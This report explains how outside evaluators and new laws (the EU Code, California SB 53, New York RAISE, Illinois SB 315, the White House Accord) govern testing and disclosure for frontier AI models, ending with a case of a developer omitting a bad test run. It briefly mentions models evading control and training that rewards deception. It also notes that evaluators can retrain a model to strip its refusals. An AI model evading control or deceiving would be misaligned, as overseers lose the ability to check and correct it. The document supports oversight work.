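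Disclosure norms still vary. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), attributes this to the different positions and interests of developers, governments and independent evaluators, and proposes common principles for all three. Common rules would make it more informative when a report doesn't mention redactions. At present, readers can't tell whether there were none or whether the evaluator had no right to mention them.

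### What changed because outsiders looked

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a common objection in its title. An evaluator can spend months inside a company and learn little, while the company cites the visit as proof of its openness. Access has to lead to findings that affect what the company does.

Outside evaluators have prompted changes in a few cases. A draft of METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, largely because Anthropic had revised its report, although METR had also added some new points. OpenAI supplied four times as many transcripts after METR explained what was missing from the first set. It also acted on half of the recommendations from its gpt-oss reviewers, including most of the urgent ones.

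The companies in these examples volunteered for review, and they or their chosen evaluators wrote the accounts. Most of the changes improved a report or a set of data, and none stopped a release. METR's review of Opus 4 and 4.1 covered models that were already in use. So far, outside work has corrected developers' claims about their models more than it has changed their decisions about those models.

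The embedded pilots could provide better evidence, because Apollo and METR are examining training that is still under OpenAI's control. If Apollo found that a kind of training rewarded deception, OpenAI could stop using it before training the next model. However, Apollo can find such problems only in the part of the training it is allowed to see.

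## What do laws and official guidance require?

Outside evaluators have mostly seen what developers chose to show them. The European Union and three US states now require some disclosure, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The state laws regulate what developers publish about their tests but let them choose which tests to run, while the EU's rules also cover how to test.

The EU's AI Act covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice, which these developers can sign as one way to show that they comply. In the US, California came first with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York's RAISE Act follows the text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence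 Safety Measures Act*.

| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Test quality | Valid and reproducible evaluations | Developer describes its own approach | Developer describes its own approach "in detail" | Developer describes its own approach |
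| Records | Report on risks and tests for the EU's AI Office | Redacted passages, for five years | Redacted passages, for five years | Redacted passages, for five years, and audit reports for longer |
| Outside checks | External evaluators, with exceptions | Developer states how far it used them | Developer states how far it used them | The same, plus an annual audit |
| Publication | Public summary in some cases | Summary of results at release | Summary of results at release | Summary of results at release, in machine-readable form |
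| False statements | Fines for misleading answers to the Commission | Ban, with a good-faith exception | Ban, with a good-faith exception | Ban, with a good-faith exception |

### What the three states require

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three state acts as variations on one template. The acts cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They concern only catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A misleading score for medical advice would normally fall outside these acts.

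A large developer has to publish a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, tests for them and uses third parties. When it releases a model, it has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can contain all of this. STREAM recommends that developers also report the number of runs, the margin of error and the checkpoint behind each score. The acts don't require these details, so a developer could honestly report a poor test and still comply.

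A developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. If it promises in its framework to report the average of all runs, the law requires it to do so. Precise promises are valuable to the public but risky for the developer, so the developer has a reason to keep its framework vague.

None of the three acts contains a general duty to keep transcripts or logs. If a developer redacts part of a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years. Leaving a run out of the original document isn't a redaction, so this rule doesn't stop the developer from deleting that run.

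California and Illinois protect employees who report violations, but only those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the evaluation harness might see an unwelcome score but not clearly belong to this group, although general whistleblower laws may protect them. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

Legislators softened California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before they took effect. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to SB 53 exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's regulators may still add reporting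 requirements by rule, so they could perhaps ask for the number of evaluation runs without needing a new law.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a large consulting contract between them would disqualify the auditor.

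The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that requires companies to report results and bans misleading statements. That gives the auditor grounds to compare a system card with the runs behind it, and a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. But the act doesn't require the auditor to read transcripts or repeat a test. An auditor could focus on whether the company has the right policies and staff, and never notice that a score is wrong.

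The developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then writes a report covering the developer's internal controls, any material deviations from the act, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The state authorities are also entitled only to a redacted copy.

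Illinois law is unclear about when developers must start publishing results. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its rules on frameworks and audits start a year later. The rule on publishing results has no start date of its own, which suggests that it applies from 2027. But the published summaries must cover assessments made under the framework, which a developer doesn't need until 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the law firm wrote before the governor signed the bill, also treats the duty as starting in 2028.

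### The EU Code and "appropriate" access

The AI Act itself requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. Under the act as adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 2 August 2025, and the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026. A developer that doesn't sign the Code has to show compliance in another way.

The Code is the only one of the four instruments that sets a standard for the tests themselves. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, it requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result comes from what the test was meant to vary or measure, rather than from a fault such as a crashed harness. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and tests, and must normally involve independent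 external evaluators. They are exempt if, for example, they searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

Signatories to the Code must give external evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to test it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or "other more innovative processes", but the Code doesn't define what these terms mean in practice. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels that they believe correspond to these terms.

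| Level | Access to the model | Information | Term in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read outputs | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Also see some internal values, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full access, including internal activations and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the test |

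Evaluators with more access to a model are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. An evaluator who can retrain the model, for instance, can remove its refusals and test what information it can provide. Evaluators with more time can also find faults that make a model look more dangerous than it is. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that wider access could expose trade secrets and take up the company's staff time, but think secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated contact person could limit both problems. They note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some outside assessments have lasted more than 20 working days.

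Real arrangements don't always fit one level. Transluce can read raw reasoning at OpenAI, which Charnock and colleagues still count as AL1-style access to the model. But Transluce can also see training transcripts and internal safety documents, which is far more than minimal information. The levels have no official status. If the AI Office adopted them, a developer could argue that letting outsiders send prompts for a few days counts as best practice.

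### The international network's guide

The network's July 2026 guide is voluntary advice for third-party evaluators. It covers running a test in more detail than the state acts do. It recommends that evaluators keep full logs, including those of any AI judge, label every version of the test code, and record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. Its glossary describes preregistration as best practice and recommends that evaluators draft and approve their experiments and report before they start working with the model.

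The guide also explains how to keep the questions used to tune a test setup separate from those that produce the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. The smaller final set makes the result less precise. For a score of 80% on a 400-question test, using only 100 questions for the final run doubles the standard error from 2 points to 4. The guide describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a very large test doesn't need such a big tuning set.

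It covers only automatically scored tests, mostly of capabilities, and leaves out refusal tests, tests of a model's tendencies and the interpretation of results. It also leaves out tests of agents, though it says many of its practices apply to them. The hacking tests that led OpenAI to classify Astra as Critical are therefore largely outside its scope.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). At the launch on 29 September, the vice president stressed that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles,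 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments legally binding.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the government's AI task force met the six companies in December and gave them until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start a month before there is a common standard to audit against.

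The White House says the auditors will "monitor model safety", according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. That could mean rerunning dangerous-capability tests, reading transcripts or only checking that employees followed company procedures. The phrase is too vague to tell which, but the emphasis on internal controls and boards suggests something closer to a corporate audit than to METR's work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. That is a fair question, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance services and could gain from stricter requirements for auditors.

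### If a developer leaves out a bad run

Suppose a large developer tests whether its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and treats 80% as the threshold for concern. The first run scores 83% and the second 78%. In its system card, the developer reports only the 78% and states that the model is below the threshold, although the two runs average 80.5%.

| Instrument | Does this appear to be a breach? | Who could discover it? | Possible penalty |
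|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, if the developer also hides the run from the AI Office | AI Office or an external evaluator | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Probably, unless the developer acted reasonably and in good faith | An employee or the Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The same, from 2027 | An employee, the Attorney General or the state's new AI office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
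| SB 315 | The same, from 2027 | An employee or the Attorney General, and an auditor from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| White House Accord | Unclear | The outside auditor, if the job includes checking test runs | None under a voluntary accord |
| International network's guide | Not a legal breach, but contrary to its advice if the developer kept no record | Anyone with access to the logs | None |

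The strongest argument under the state acts is that the statement is misleading. The 78% is accurate, but readers would take it to mean that the model tested below the threshold, when it scored above it in one of the two runs. The omission also seems material, since the missing score could have changed the release decision. But none of the acts defines "material" or "misleading", so a court would have to decide.

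It's less clear that the developer has failed to report its results. The acts require only summaries, which can leave things out. The developer could also argue that the first run was a trial and not part of its formal assessment. If the developer promised in its framework to report every run, that defence would be much weaker.

The outcome could depend on the good-faith exception. If the first run crashed halfway and the developer had good reason to discard it, the developer probably committed no breach. It is less clear whether the exception covers a tester who sincerely distrusts high scores and reruns only those, because the statement must be reasonable as well as sincere. An Attorney General could cite the international network's guide as evidence of what careful testers do, but the guide has no legal force in these states.

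In the EU, much depends on what the developer tells the regulator. Reporting a score picked from two runs fits poorly with the Code's requirement that evaluations be valid and reproducible, but the picked run may itself have followed a sound procedure. The case is clearer if the Commission formally requests all the runs and the developer leaves one out, because the AI Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to such requests. The Commission can also demand access to the model and test it.

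Possible fines are much larger in the EU than under the state acts. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer under the state acts, earns about $1.4 million a day, so a $1 million fine would be less than a day's revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover is about 11 days' revenue, and for a company this small the €15 million alternative may be about as high. The state acts leave unclear whether each misleading score counts as a separate violation, which could raise the total. They also ban misleading statements by smaller frontier developers, but their penalty sections apply only to large ones.

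Outsiders would have trouble finding the missing run by repeating the test, because chance alone could explain a rerun that scored 83%. They would most likely learn of it only if an employee spoke up or someone read the developer's logs. From 2028 an Illinois auditor may ask for those logs, but the developer might already have deleted them. None of the state acts requires the developer to send a hash to an outsider at the start of each run, which would at least let the auditor know that a run was missing.
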